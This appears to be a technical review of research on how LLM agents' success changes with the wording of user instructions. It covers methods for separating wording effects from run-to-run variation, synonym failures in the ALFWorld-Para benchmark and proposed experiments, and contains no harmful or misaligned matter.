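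## How can an effect of wording be told from run-to-run variation?

Suppose an agent completes a task 60% of the time, whether the customer writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". A tester who runs each wording once will get one success and one failure 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The tester might then conclude that the wording mattered, although it had no effect.

Run-to-run variation also makes real effects hard to see. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time with one wording and 50% with the other, single runs of the two disagree 50% of the time. But two runs of the same wording would also disagree, 42% of the time for the first and 50% for the second, or 46% on average. With success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the difference is always

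disagreement between wordings − average disagreement between reruns = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A 20-point drop in the success rate therefore adds only 4 points of disagreement, and the other 46 points would have been there without any rewording.

### Variance between wordings and between reruns

To separate the two, a tester has to run every wording several times. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the results *y* on one task splits into two parts:

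Var(*y*) = Var(*p*_w) + mean of *p*_w(1 − *p*_w)

Here *p*_w is the success rate with wording *w*, and both terms are calculated over all the wordings. Var(*p*_w) is the variance between wordings, which is zero if every wording has the same success rate. The other term is the variance between reruns of the same wording, which is zero if each wording always succeeds or always fails.

The table shows invented results for two agents on the same task, with five runs of each wording.

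| Wording | Agent A, five runs | Success rate | Agent B, five runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my subscription" | 1 1 1 0 1 | 0.8 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1.0 |
| "End my plan" | 0 1 0 0 1 | 0.4 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.0 |
| "Stop my membership" | 1 1 0 1 0 | 0.6 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1.0 |
| "Don't charge me again" | 1 0 1 1 0 | 0.6 | 1 0 0 1 0 | 0.4 |

Both agents succeed in 12 of 20 runs, so both have a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For agent A, 0.02 of this is between wordings and 0.22 is between reruns of the same wording. For agent B, 0.18 is between wordings and 0.06 is between reruns. Wording therefore accounts for 8% of the variance for agent A and 75% for agent B, but a tester who stopped after the first run of each wording would have recorded the same four results for both.

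Even the 8% is probably too high, because success rates based on five runs differ by chance. If all four wordings had a true success rate of 0.6, the measured variance between them would still average 0.036. Agent A's variance is below that level, so its results give no sign of an effect, while agent B's is five times that level.

Some real results look like agent B's. In Kozachek and Srivastava's college scenario, about two-thirds of the variance in Qwen's requests for an instruction lies between wordings, though this was one of their most extreme results.

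With many tasks, the calculation has to be done separately for each task and the results then averaged. Otherwise, differences in difficulty between tasks would be mixed with the effects of wording.

### How much agents vary when the prompt stays the same

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and unit tests check the repair. They tested three open models in two scaffolds, at each model's recommended temperature and at zero. They ran the whole benchmark ten times for each combination, which produced 60,000 trajectories. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation across the ten runs, in percentage points.

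| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

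The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, ten runs should span about 4.6 points on average. So someone who tried ten wordings once each and found a similar spread would have no evidence that wording mattered.

Results on individual tasks varied far more than the averages. At temperature 1.0 in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five runs it would solve 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. The difference, 37.4%, is the share of tasks it would solve in some runs but not others. When five runs give mixed results, four or six of the ten possible pairs of runs disagree, so two runs chosen at random would disagree on between 15% and 22% of all tasks. A study with one run per wording would count these disagreements as changed results.

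Devstral-2 was steadier in nano-agent, where 27% of tasks had mixed results over five runs. In R2E-Gym at temperature zero, the same model had the study's largest gain from retrying, 24.9 points between one run and five. The scaffold therefore affects run-to-run variation as well as the average score, although Bjarnason and colleagues take the nano-agent result as a sign that stronger agents are more consistent.

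Voice agents show even more clearly that average scores can stay steady while results on individual tasks change. *Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested whether agents could collect details such as names, addresses and dates from a simulated caller and store them exactly. One agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, passed 74.5%, 75.5% and 77.0% of 200 tasks in three repeats. Only 103 tasks passed every time, 86 changed outcome at least once, and the other 11 failed every time. On average, two repeats disagreed on about 29% of tasks, although their scores differed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

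If every task had had the same 75.7% chance of success, about 110 would have changed outcome between runs. The actual number is not much lower, so on many tasks the agent had a real chance of both passing and failing. The difficulty came mainly from speech, since a text version of the agent passed all 200 tasks.

Repeated runs of a test like this may not use identical input. The caller is a language model, so its phrasing can change between runs, and Ray and Barres don't state whether they also changed its voice. The simulated customers in τ-bench raise the same problem. Some of the apparent run-to-run variation may therefore be sensitivity to the caller's wording, and subtracting all of that variation would underestimate the effect of wording.

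In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, to find out which parts of an agent's behaviour vary. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so the variation came from the models, which all ran at temperature 1.0. Yagubyan compared the sequences of tools used in each pair of runs. If one run searches, looks up a contact and sends an email, and another skips the lookup, they differ by one edit out of three steps and have a similarity of 0.67.

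The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments that the models passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, matched less well, at 0.69. Differences in the arguments did not predict failure, but differences in the sequence of tools did. In the more consistent half of the model-task combinations, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Part of this link comes from the grading, because a run that leaves out a required tool fails automatically and also lowers the similarity. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every change in a trajectory does harm.

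Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps. The tasks were short, and even the hard ones averaged three tool calls, so runs had few later steps at which to diverge. The 60% figure doesn't show where longer runs would diverge.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Identical prompts often produce different text even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a processor keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

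Processors keep many more digits than this, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. These additions run in parallel, and their order can change from one run to the next and can also depend on how many other requests the server is processing at the same time. Rabanser and colleagues list both causes, and Bjarnason and colleagues add differences in hardware.

Such errors are tiny, so they can change which token is chosen only when the top candidates are nearly tied. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and later differences can be much larger.

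Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs in nano-agent and counted tokens from the start of the model's own text to the first difference. At the recommended temperatures, the median first difference came at token 9 for Qwen3-32B and token 5 for DeepSWE-preview. At temperature zero, it came at tokens 32 and 56, respectively. Temperature zero therefore delayed the first difference by a few dozen tokens, in trajectories that usually run to thousands of tokens.

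In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to part of Django, a Python framework for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded. The failed run had also found the right file and made its mistake later, so we can't tell from this example whether the change of phrase caused the mistake, although Bjarnason and colleagues present it as a small difference that cascaded into opposite outcomes.

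Temperature zero did not make the scores steadier either. The standard deviation was the same or higher for all six combinations of model and scaffold. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so temperature zero may not make agents less consistent, but a large improvement is unlikely. Temperature zero can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview's average score in R2E-Gym fell from 34.4% to 19.2%, so its sensitivity to wording at temperature zero may differ from its sensitivity in normal use.

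### How studies of rewording handled repeats

In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo compared all five variants of each question with the same single run of the original, and reported neither reruns nor the temperature. If that run happened to give an unusual answer, all five variants could appear to have changed it. Run-to-run variation should largely cancel out in the difference between the rates of changed answers for rewordings and for presentation changes, but it still affects each rate on its own.

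The same problem affects Zhang and Guo's account of how reasoning drifts after a rewording. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of an identical prompt also produce different text, often within the first sentence or two. Some of the drift that Zhang and Guo observed from the second step onwards would therefore occur without any rewording, so only the drift beyond that level is evidence of an effect of wording.

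Rabanser and colleagues did rerun identical prompts. They used the five runs of each task to calculate a score for outcome consistency, which is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task with four successes scores 0.36. For five runs, the score converts directly into the rate at which two reruns disagree:

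disagreement = 0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency)

An agent with a score of 0.8 would thus give different outcomes on 12.5% of tasks between two runs of the same prompt. The share of outcomes that change under rewording should be judged against this baseline. But Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect of rewording as a ratio of average accuracies and don't compare reworded runs with reruns task by task. They also don't state how often they ran each rewording. For reasoning models, which have no adjustable temperature, differences between reruns come from random sampling as well as rounding errors.

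Ray and Barres used such a baseline, although they varied the sound of the call, not the wording of the request. In three ordinary runs, 103 of the 200 tasks passed every time. When they replaced two of those runs with a noisy call and a call full of interruptions, only 77 did. Without the ordinary repeats, a reader might have blamed the difficult calls for all 123 tasks that failed at least once, but 97 had done so in the three ordinary runs alone.

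*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) also repeated each rewording, but to study extra instructions that make coding agents reason longer, such as a request to think deeply. It tested several phrasings of each instruction, with three runs per phrasing. For three such instructions, every phrasing increased reasoning, while unrelated text of the same length changed it by no more than 5%. Repeated runs agreed on success or failure in 81–97% of cases, so these agents were fairly steady. However, the paper mainly compared how much the agents reasoned, and it doesn't show whether rewording the task itself would have made them fail.

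*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used single-answer tests to ask models what to protect first in dilemmas such as a dog and a watercolour painting left out in the rain. It ran each paraphrase four times. Across 262 prompts, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable shift in its average choice, though opposite changes in individual answers could have cancelled out.

### Mere noise, or the same near ties?

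Run-to-run variation may simply be noise that inflates the apparent effect of wording, in which case researchers should subtract it and study what remains. Or it may come from the same weakness that makes agents sensitive to wording. When two of an agent's options are nearly tied, either a rounding error or a rewording could change which one it picks. Near ties also occur in single-answer tests, so this would support the shared-cause account.

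Even if wording has no effect, the tasks that change outcome on reruns will overlap with those that change outcome on rewording, so simply comparing the two groups can't separate an effect of wording from run-to-run variation. In that case, a task with a 50% success rate often changes outcome between any two runs, whatever their wording, while a task with a 100% success rate never does.

A better version would use three sets of runs for each task. The tester would use the first set, with the original wording, to sort tasks into steady and unsteady ones, then compare the success rates of a second set with the original wording and a third set with new wording. Using separate sets keeps a lucky or unlucky run from affecting both the sorting and the comparison. The table shows what different results would favour.

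| Effect of rewording, beyond reruns | What it favours |
|---|---|
| None on either kind of task | Run-to-run variation is noise that explains the apparent effect of wording |
| Mostly on unsteady tasks | Rounding errors and rewording tip the same near ties |
| As large on steady tasks as on unsteady ones | Rewording does something that rounding errors can't, such as making the agent misread the request every time |

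Agent B in the invented example shows the last pattern. It always succeeds with "cancel my subscription" and always fails with "end my plan", so it is very unlikely to have been near a tie with either wording. This doesn't prove that agents have a separate cause of failure, because a model might misread "end my plan" just as consistently in a multiple-choice question.

If rewording mostly affected tasks whose results already vary between runs, that would show that near ties make tasks vulnerable to both rewording and run-to-run randomness. It would not show that the two work the same way inside the model, because the same shift in log-odds always lowers a success rate near 50% more than one near 100%. To connect agents with single-answer tests, a researcher would have to find the same pattern in both.

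None of the studies described here made this comparison. In Yagubyan's tests, the models' behaviour varied most on vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The arguments they passed to tools had a similarity of 0.52 on these tasks and 0.72 on the others. Rewording would probably also matter most on vague requests, because they leave several reasonable actions open. But Yagubyan tested only four such tasks, didn't reword them, and ran the models at temperature 1.0, where the variation came mainly from random sampling.

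The cost of repeats may explain why such comparisons are rare. For average scores, Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of runs of the benchmark that each condition needs:

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per wording, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 36. Comparing two wordings on 500 tasks therefore takes about 36,000 trajectories to detect a one-point loss.

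Individual tasks need even more repeats. By a similar formula, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 40% one on a single task takes about 95 runs with each wording. A practical overlap test would therefore have to pool results from many tasks within the steady and unsteady groups.

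## Do agents fail on rewordings that the same model understands?

Small agents often fail on rewordings that the same model understands. In tests by Kim and colleagues, fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters matched nearly 80% of reworded object names to the right object when asked directly. As agents, the same models completed fewer than 20% of household tasks that used those names. The separate-causes account predicts this pattern, but the gap could also arise because the direct questions were easier than the tasks.

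### Household tasks in 29 wordings

Kim and colleagues built their benchmark, ALFWorld-Para, on ALFWorld, a simulated home that an agent explores through text. For the task "put some book on sidetable", the agent first receives a list of the furniture in the room. It must go to a table or open a drawer to find out what is there. On the dining table it might find an alarm clock, a laptop and "book 3". It must then take the book to a side table, and it has 50 steps for the whole task.

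ALFWorld's original instructions follow 12 fixed templates. Kim and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash reword the objects and the request separately in 226 of these instructions. It changed the objects in two ways, by adding a word ("hardcover book") or replacing the name ("novel"). It changed the request in nine ways, including using a new verb, asking a question ("is the book in the sidetable yet?") and giving a hint ("the sidetable is currently missing a book"). Combining the object and request changes adds 18 more types, for a total of 29 types of rewording and 6,554 reworded instructions.

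Five of the models had 7 to 24 billion parameters and no training on the tasks. The others were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Kim and colleagues compared four training algorithms (PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA). The fine-tuned agents were trained only on instructions from the fixed templates.

Every model's success rate fell on the reworded instructions, with relative losses of 21% to 52%. GiGPO-7B, the best agent on the original instructions, fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. The table gives success rates (%) for some of the models, and its last three columns are averages over different rewordings of the request.

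| Agent | Original instruction | Object names kept | Word added to names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3-24B, not fine-tuned | 80.7 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, not fine-tuned | 82.1 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 54.0 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 5.9 |
| PPO-7B | 86.0 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 10.6 |
| GRPO-7B | 75.8 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 19.7 |
| GiGPO-7B | 95.8 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
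| StraTA-7B | 92.1 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 |

Replaced names appear in 10 of the 29 types of rewording but account for about 85% of GiGPO-7B's loss. The overall figure of 61.8% therefore depends heavily on how many of the rewordings replace a name.

Kim and colleagues call the replacements synonyms, but some are narrower terms, such as "gala" for an apple and "merlot" for a wine bottle. An agent told to find a gala can't tell whether an "apple" it finds is one, so it may be reasonable to look elsewhere first. Three people from the research group compared 328 rewordings with the originals, and after reviewing split votes the team counted 319 as equivalent. All nine failures came from replaced words, such as "cackleberry" for an egg. About 113 of the 328 probably had replaced object names, so roughly 8% of that group may have been unclear, which is far too few to explain a fall from 89% to 12%.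 However, the human judges, unlike the agents, could consult a list of the objects in ALFWorld.

### What the models knew

The agents might have failed because training on a few templates had erased their knowledge of other names. To test this, Kim and colleagues asked the model directly about all 111 replacement names in the benchmark. For each name, they listed the 82 labels that ALFWorld uses and asked which one the name referred to, so a random guess would be right 1.2% of the time. They worded each question in five ways, and in one of them they told the model that it was a household robot.

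The 7B models answered nearly 80% of the questions correctly and the 1.5B models about 50%. Fine-tuning made almost no difference. The names that the 7B models missed in all five forms were mostly obscure, such as "range eye" for a stove burner.

An instruction usually names both an object and a place to put it, so a model that recognises each name with a probability of 0.8, independently, recognises both 64% of the time. GiGPO-7B completed 89% of tasks with the original names, so its knowledge should have allowed it to complete about 57% of tasks with replaced names (64% of 89%), but it completed 12%.

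The agents usually did find the object. Kim and colleagues measured how often an agent took the target at steps when it was in view and the agent had not yet taken it. Fine-tuned agents took it at over 90% of these steps with the original names and at between 20% and 56% with synonyms.

An agent that takes the target book on the fifth step that the book is in view scores 20%, so the lower figures do not mean that the agents left most targets behind. The measure also doesn't cover where the object belongs, so it misses cases where an agent picks up the right book but never recognises the "end table" as the side table.

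### A repair that restores the original name

Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to binding, the matching of the user's words to objects in the environment. If an agent is asked for a novel and finds a book, it has to decide whether the user meant that book or whether there is a closer match in an unopened drawer. Their fix, BINDIntent, makes this decision outside the model and then rewrites the instruction.

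At every step, the program compares the user's word with each label the agent has seen so far. It measures how far apart they are with ConceptNet Numberbatch, a published set of word vectors that places related words close together. At first it accepts only exact matches, and it allows more distant ones as the run goes on. It then estimates the probability *p* that an object the agent has not yet seen would be a worse match than the best one so far. If *k* places remain unexplored, the probability that the best match will stay the best is

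*P* = *p*ᵏ

With *p* at 0.95, *P* is about 60% when ten places remain and 90% when two remain. The program commits to the match at random, so that the chance of having committed by a given step equals the highest value *P* has reached by then. Once it has committed, the agent receives "book" wherever the user wrote "novel".

The repair raised fine-tuned agents' success on tasks with synonyms by 17.5 to 49.1 percentage points without retraining. It changed their success on tasks with the original object names by at most 3 points.

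Two simpler methods help explain why it worked. One immediately replaces each name with the closest label seen so far. The other asks the agent's own model, at every step, to say which of the objects seen so far the user meant, or to answer "none". The table gives the success rates of two 7B agents in per cent.

| How the name is matched | GiGPO-7B, names kept | GiGPO-7B, synonyms | StraTA-7B, names kept | StraTA-7B, synonyms |
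|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the agent alone | 89.2 | 12.1 | 89.6 | 15.0 |
| Closest label at once | 62.5 | 41.9 | 67.2 | 51.4 |
| Separate question to the model | 86.7 | 23.9 | 85.0 | 41.9 |
| BINDIntent | 88.9 | 57.6 | 89.2 | 44.3 |

Matching names to objects immediately helped when the instruction used a synonym, but it lowered performance by more than 20 points when the instruction already used the right name. In those cases, the program replaced the right name with another object's name before the agent had found the right object. It therefore makes sense to be cautious about inexact matches when the agent can't see the whole environment.

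The separate question gives the most direct comparison between answering and acting, because both used the same model and the same incomplete list of objects. The question raised StraTA-7B's success on synonyms by 27 points, almost as much as BINDIntent did, so that model evidently had knowledge it did not use when choosing actions. The question helped the other three 7B agents by only 10 to 12 points and the 1.5B agents by at most 5. These agents seem to have much of the same difficulty even with a direct question when the list is incomplete. However, Kim and colleagues report task success, not answer accuracy, so wrong answers early in a run may also have sent agents after the wrong objects.

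### A failure of binding or a dependence on familiar words?

Kim and colleagues think the failure comes from acting with partial information. The model knows what the word means, but it can't tell whether a better match is still hidden. If they are right, a single-answer test that lists all the options would not reveal the problem.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model relies on the same word appearing in both the instruction and the environment. An agent trained on ALFWorld's templates always finds an object whose label exactly matches the instruction. It can succeed by looking for that match, and its training never rewards it for accepting a different name. Models could rely on matching words in single-answer tests too, which would support the shared-cause account.

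BINDIntent does not help distinguish between these explanations. It supplies the match and restores the familiar word in one step, so it should work under either explanation. It also gets its synonyms from outside the model.

The models without fine-tuning provide better evidence, and they suggest that the weakness comes from the original model and that training on templates left it in place. With synonyms, the original Qwen2.5-7B's success rate fell from 46.4% to 5.9%, a relative loss of 87%. The four 7B agents fine-tuned from it lost between 71% and 86%, so fine-tuning raised their starting success rates without increasing the share they lost. Larger models without fine-tuning lost 42% to 59%, so the weakness may be smaller in more capable models. None of the models had more than 24 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind today's leading agents.

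Results from a second benchmark suggest that hidden objects matter too. Kim and colleagues reworded tasks from ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, and tested four fine-tuned 7B agents. Synonyms lowered the average score from 50.9 to 29.9, a relative loss of 41%, while rewording only the request left it almost unchanged. The loss was smaller than in ALFWorld, perhaps because ScienceWorld hides fewer objects, since it shows the agent everything in the current room, including the contents of containers. But ScienceWorld also gives partial credit and has different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

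The direct questions and the agent tasks differ in more than whether the model has to act. Each question supplied all 82 labels, guaranteed that one was correct, and asked about a single name. The agent had an incomplete list, no such guarantee, and usually two names to match, and it also had to carry out the task. Giving an agent the full list of labels at the start would have shown how much of the failure comes from partial information, but Kim and colleagues did not do this.

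### Agents that overfit to their training prompt

Training on one fixed prompt can make an agent depend on much more than object names. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, call this prompt overfitting. They trained small models in two text environments, a grid of rooms to navigate and a set of household tasks. Every prompt contained the goal, the possible actions, the agent's inventory and a description of the scene, which they wrote in four ways:

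- with line breaks between the parts
- with the parts in another order
- with tags around the parts, as in a web page
- as ordinary prose

After training on the first version, two models from the Flan-T5 family succeeded in over 90% of the household tasks, up from at most 45% before training. Their success fell by around 30% when the same information was given as prose. In the grid environment, success fell by a similar amount after the switch to tags. Most of the changes tested are to formatting, and even the prose version changes layout and wording together, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewording alone.

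Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Two different situations in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99, while the same situation in two formats had a similarity of only 0.37 to 0.55. Training barely changed these values, so it did not create this separation by format. Similarly, fine-tuning did not create the weakness with synonyms in Kim and colleagues' tests.

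Their repair added a term to the training objective that pulls together the hidden states for the same situation in different formats and pushes apart those for different situations. The smallest model then succeeded 92% of the time on a fifth format unseen in training, compared with 77% for a version trained on all four formats without the extra term. The repair also improved direct answers about the environment. Accuracy on object-counting questions rose to 52%, from 25% with training on all four formats. This is a gain in knowledge, but it doesn't show that the direct answers became less sensitive to wording.

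The agents in ALFWorld-Para were less sensitive to rewording than those Aissi and colleagues tested. GiGPO-7B had trained on only 12 templates but still had a success rate of 89% when the request was reworded and the object names stayed the same. So training on fixed instructions does not make an agent depend equally on every part of them. The object names may matter more because they link the instruction to labels in the environment. But Aissi and colleagues' main results come from older models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the difference could also be due to the strength of the models.

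### When an instruction arrives in pieces

An agent can also lack information because the user hasn't provided it yet. A customer might write "end my plan" and explain two messages later that they mean their phone plan. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing them over several turns.

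Laban and colleagues separated a model's aptitude, its score in its better runs, from its unreliability, the gap between its better and worse runs. Aptitude fell by an average of 16% when the instruction came in pieces. Reliability changed more, with an average gap of 50 percentage points between the best and worst runs of the same instruction. They found that models guessed at full answers too early and then relied too much on those answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and wrote overly long replies that introduced further assumptions.

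Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. They divide the probability of a response *R*, given a conversation *C*, into two parts:

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*)

The sum covers every possible intention *I*. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known intention, and the second is the probability it gives to that intention after reading the conversation. Suppose a model understands 60% of requests and successfully carries out 95% of those it understands. If it fails whenever it misunderstands, it succeeds 57% of the time.

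Liu and colleagues claim that a larger model can't solve this problem, because the conversation leaves out some information and the model has to assume what a typical user would want. Their evidence is that models of different sizes lose a similar share of their score. They give that share as about 60%, but elsewhere put the loss in the same experiments at about 30%, so this evidence is weak.

Liu and colleagues' own remedy also suggests that the conversation contains much of the needed information. A second model, the mediator, reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete instruction. It uses general guidelines drawn from past failures, for example that a user who hasn't approved an answer is not satisfied with it. They report that this recovers much of the lost performance. Since the guidelines describe how users behave rather than the details of the current task, the mediator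 must find most of those details in the conversation. Missing information can explain why a model guesses in the early turns, but it is a weaker explanation for failures after the user has provided the last piece.

Taking more steps does not necessarily make a model less reliable. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model call with two agents on finding the faulty component in 90 software failures. The single call received a prepared package of evidence, while the agents searched the data themselves over many steps. With GPT-6 Luna, the share of cases solved in at least one of three attempts was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for the agents than for the single call. The share solved in some attempts but not others was similar for all three methods, at 30% to 36%.

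This result is compatible with what Laban and colleagues found, although Bi and colleagues describe it as the opposite, because Bi and colleagues' agents had the whole task from the start and used the extra steps to collect evidence. Three attempts give only a rough measure of reliability, and the single call and the agents worked from different evidence.

Neither experiment measures wording sensitivity. A rewording gives the model the same information in different words, whereas an instruction given in pieces can use the same words, but the model gets some of them later. This is more like the hidden objects in ALFWorld, since in both cases the model has to decide whether it knows enough to commit. But the models in Laban and colleagues' conversations committed too early, while the agents in ALFWorld-Para often passed over the right object when it was already in front of them.

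## Which experiments would separate a shared cause from separate ones?

The household tasks in ALFWorld-Para differed from the direct questions in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the gap between them which difference caused the failures. Six experiments would help identify the cause. Published studies cover parts of them, but none appears to have run any of them in full. One reason is that research on agents' robustness has seldom varied the user's instruction. Kim and colleagues note that it has mostly varied prompt templates, tools, environments and model parameters instead.

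### Test 1: correlate the two sensitivities across models

A researcher could measure how much accuracy many models lose when single-answer test questions are reworded, and how much agents built on those models lose when their tasks are reworded, then correlate the two losses. Among equally capable models, there should be a clear positive correlation if the cause is shared and almost no correlation if the causes are separate. On the mixed account, the correlation should be positive but change with the agent's scaffold. On the scoring account, the correlation should disappear once graders judge the single answers by meaning.

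Capability is the main confound, and a partial correlation removes its influence:

*r*(*x*, *y* | *c*) = (*r*_xy − *r*_xc × *r*_yc) / √((1 − *r*_xc²)(1 − *r*_yc²))

Suppose sensitivity to wording on single-answer tests correlates at 0.5 with sensitivity to wording in multi-step agents, and each correlates at −0.7 with capability. The partial correlation between the two sensitivities, controlling for capability, is (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02, so capability would explain almost the whole relationship.

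*Beyond Compression* (2026) shows that sensitivity to wording can closely follow capability. It gave models three paraphrases of each mathematics problem, with 16 attempts at each. A problem was fragile if the model solved at least one paraphrase but not all three. During training, the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one wording rose from 53% to 89%, and the fragile share of those problems fell from 51% to 6%. The last stage of DSMath-7B's training changed neither figure much.

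Some of this link is arithmetic and would appear even if models were not sensitive to wording. A model with an independent 40% chance of solving each paraphrase would have a fragile share of 92%, while a model with an independent 90% chance would have a share of 27%.

But capability probably doesn't explain everything. *AgentPerturb* (2026) ran ten models in the same scaffold and disturbed their interactions in various ways. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on one benchmark without disturbances, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much when they were added. The models' ranking also changed between environments. With only 25 tasks per benchmark, chance may account for some of these differences.

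The number of models is another problem. To find the uncertainty in a correlation *r* across *n* models, statisticians convert it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). With the 15 models in the Princeton study and an observed correlation of 0.5, *z* is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.29. The 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.02 to 1.12, which converts back to correlations from −0.02 to 0.81. Such a result would be compatible with no relationship and with a very strong one.

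Measurement error also weakens the correlation. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance across models that reflects real differences rather than chance. The expected correlation is

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.30, or 0.44. Researchers would need about 39 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. Dividing the observed correlation by √0.30 corrects for measurement error but also widens the interval. The interval from −0.02 to 0.81 would become −0.03 to 1.48, although no correlation can exceed 1.

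The correlation could also be low because sensitivity is not one trait even within single-answer tests. Kamal and colleagues found that a model could be stable under paraphrasing but unstable under reordering of the options, and that its stability varied between datasets. The comparison therefore needs a baseline, such as the correlation between sensitivity on two different single-answer tests. If that correlation is 0.3, then a correlation of 0.3 between single answers and agents would not be evidence against a shared cause.

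Existing results can't show whether the cause is shared, because Brittlebench and the Princeton study have at most two models in common. Brittlebench includes only two models from the three companies in the Princeton study.

### Test 2: give the same items to a model and an agent

Comparing items within one model doesn't require dozens of models. The researcher would write several rewordings of each question and have the model answer every version in three ways, which are immediately, after written reasoning, and as an agent. Each combination of wording and method would need repeated runs. HotpotQA would suit this design because the relevant articles can go into the prompt for the first two methods, while the agent has to search for them.

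If there is a shared cause, rewordings that harm immediate answers should harm the agent on the same items. If the causes are separate, the agent should fail on rewordings that the model handles well in the other two conditions. Adding a condition in which the agent receives all the articles at the start would show whether missing information is responsible. The mixed account predicts overlap in the effects on early choices, but final losses that depend on the scaffold. The scoring account predicts that grading by meaning would remove most of the loss in immediate answers.

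Equal effects could look unequal if starting success rates differ, because the same shift in log-odds changes the success rate more near 50% than near 100%. The researcher should therefore compare log-odds or choose items with similar starting success rates across conditions.

This test also needs many runs. Detecting a 2-point difference between two scores on SWE-bench Verified takes 9 runs of the benchmark per wording, according to the earlier calculation. Detecting a 2-point difference between two losses takes about twice as many, or 18 runs per wording in each condition, if the run-to-run variation is the same in both conditions.

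Zhang and Guo came closest to such an experiment in *AgentDiff*, but they did not repeat runs, and their comparison of written reasoning with ReAct was too imprecise to show a difference. They did not report their extra model's immediate answers separately, but those runs could give a first look at whether the same items change in all three conditions (immediate answers, written reasoning and ReAct).

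### Test 3: change the wording at a single step

Suppose an agent told to "cancel my subscription" has completed two steps. A researcher could pause it, change the instruction to "end my plan" without changing the rest of the trajectory, and compare the probabilities of the possible third actions under the two wordings. This would measure how much the wording affects one choice. The researcher could then let the agent take its third action, restore the original wording, and continue the run to see whether the effect grows or fades.

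For small effects, the agent's total loss in success is roughly

loss ≈ ε₁*h*₁ + ε₂*h*₂ + … + ε*ₖhₖ*

where εₜ is the share of runs in which the wording changes the action at step *t*, and *h*ₜ is how much more often those runs fail. If the wording changes 2% of actions at each of ten steps, and a changed action raises the failure rate by 30 percentage points, the loss is about 6 points. In a scaffold that asks for confirmation before every cancellation, *h* might be only 10 points and the loss 2 points.

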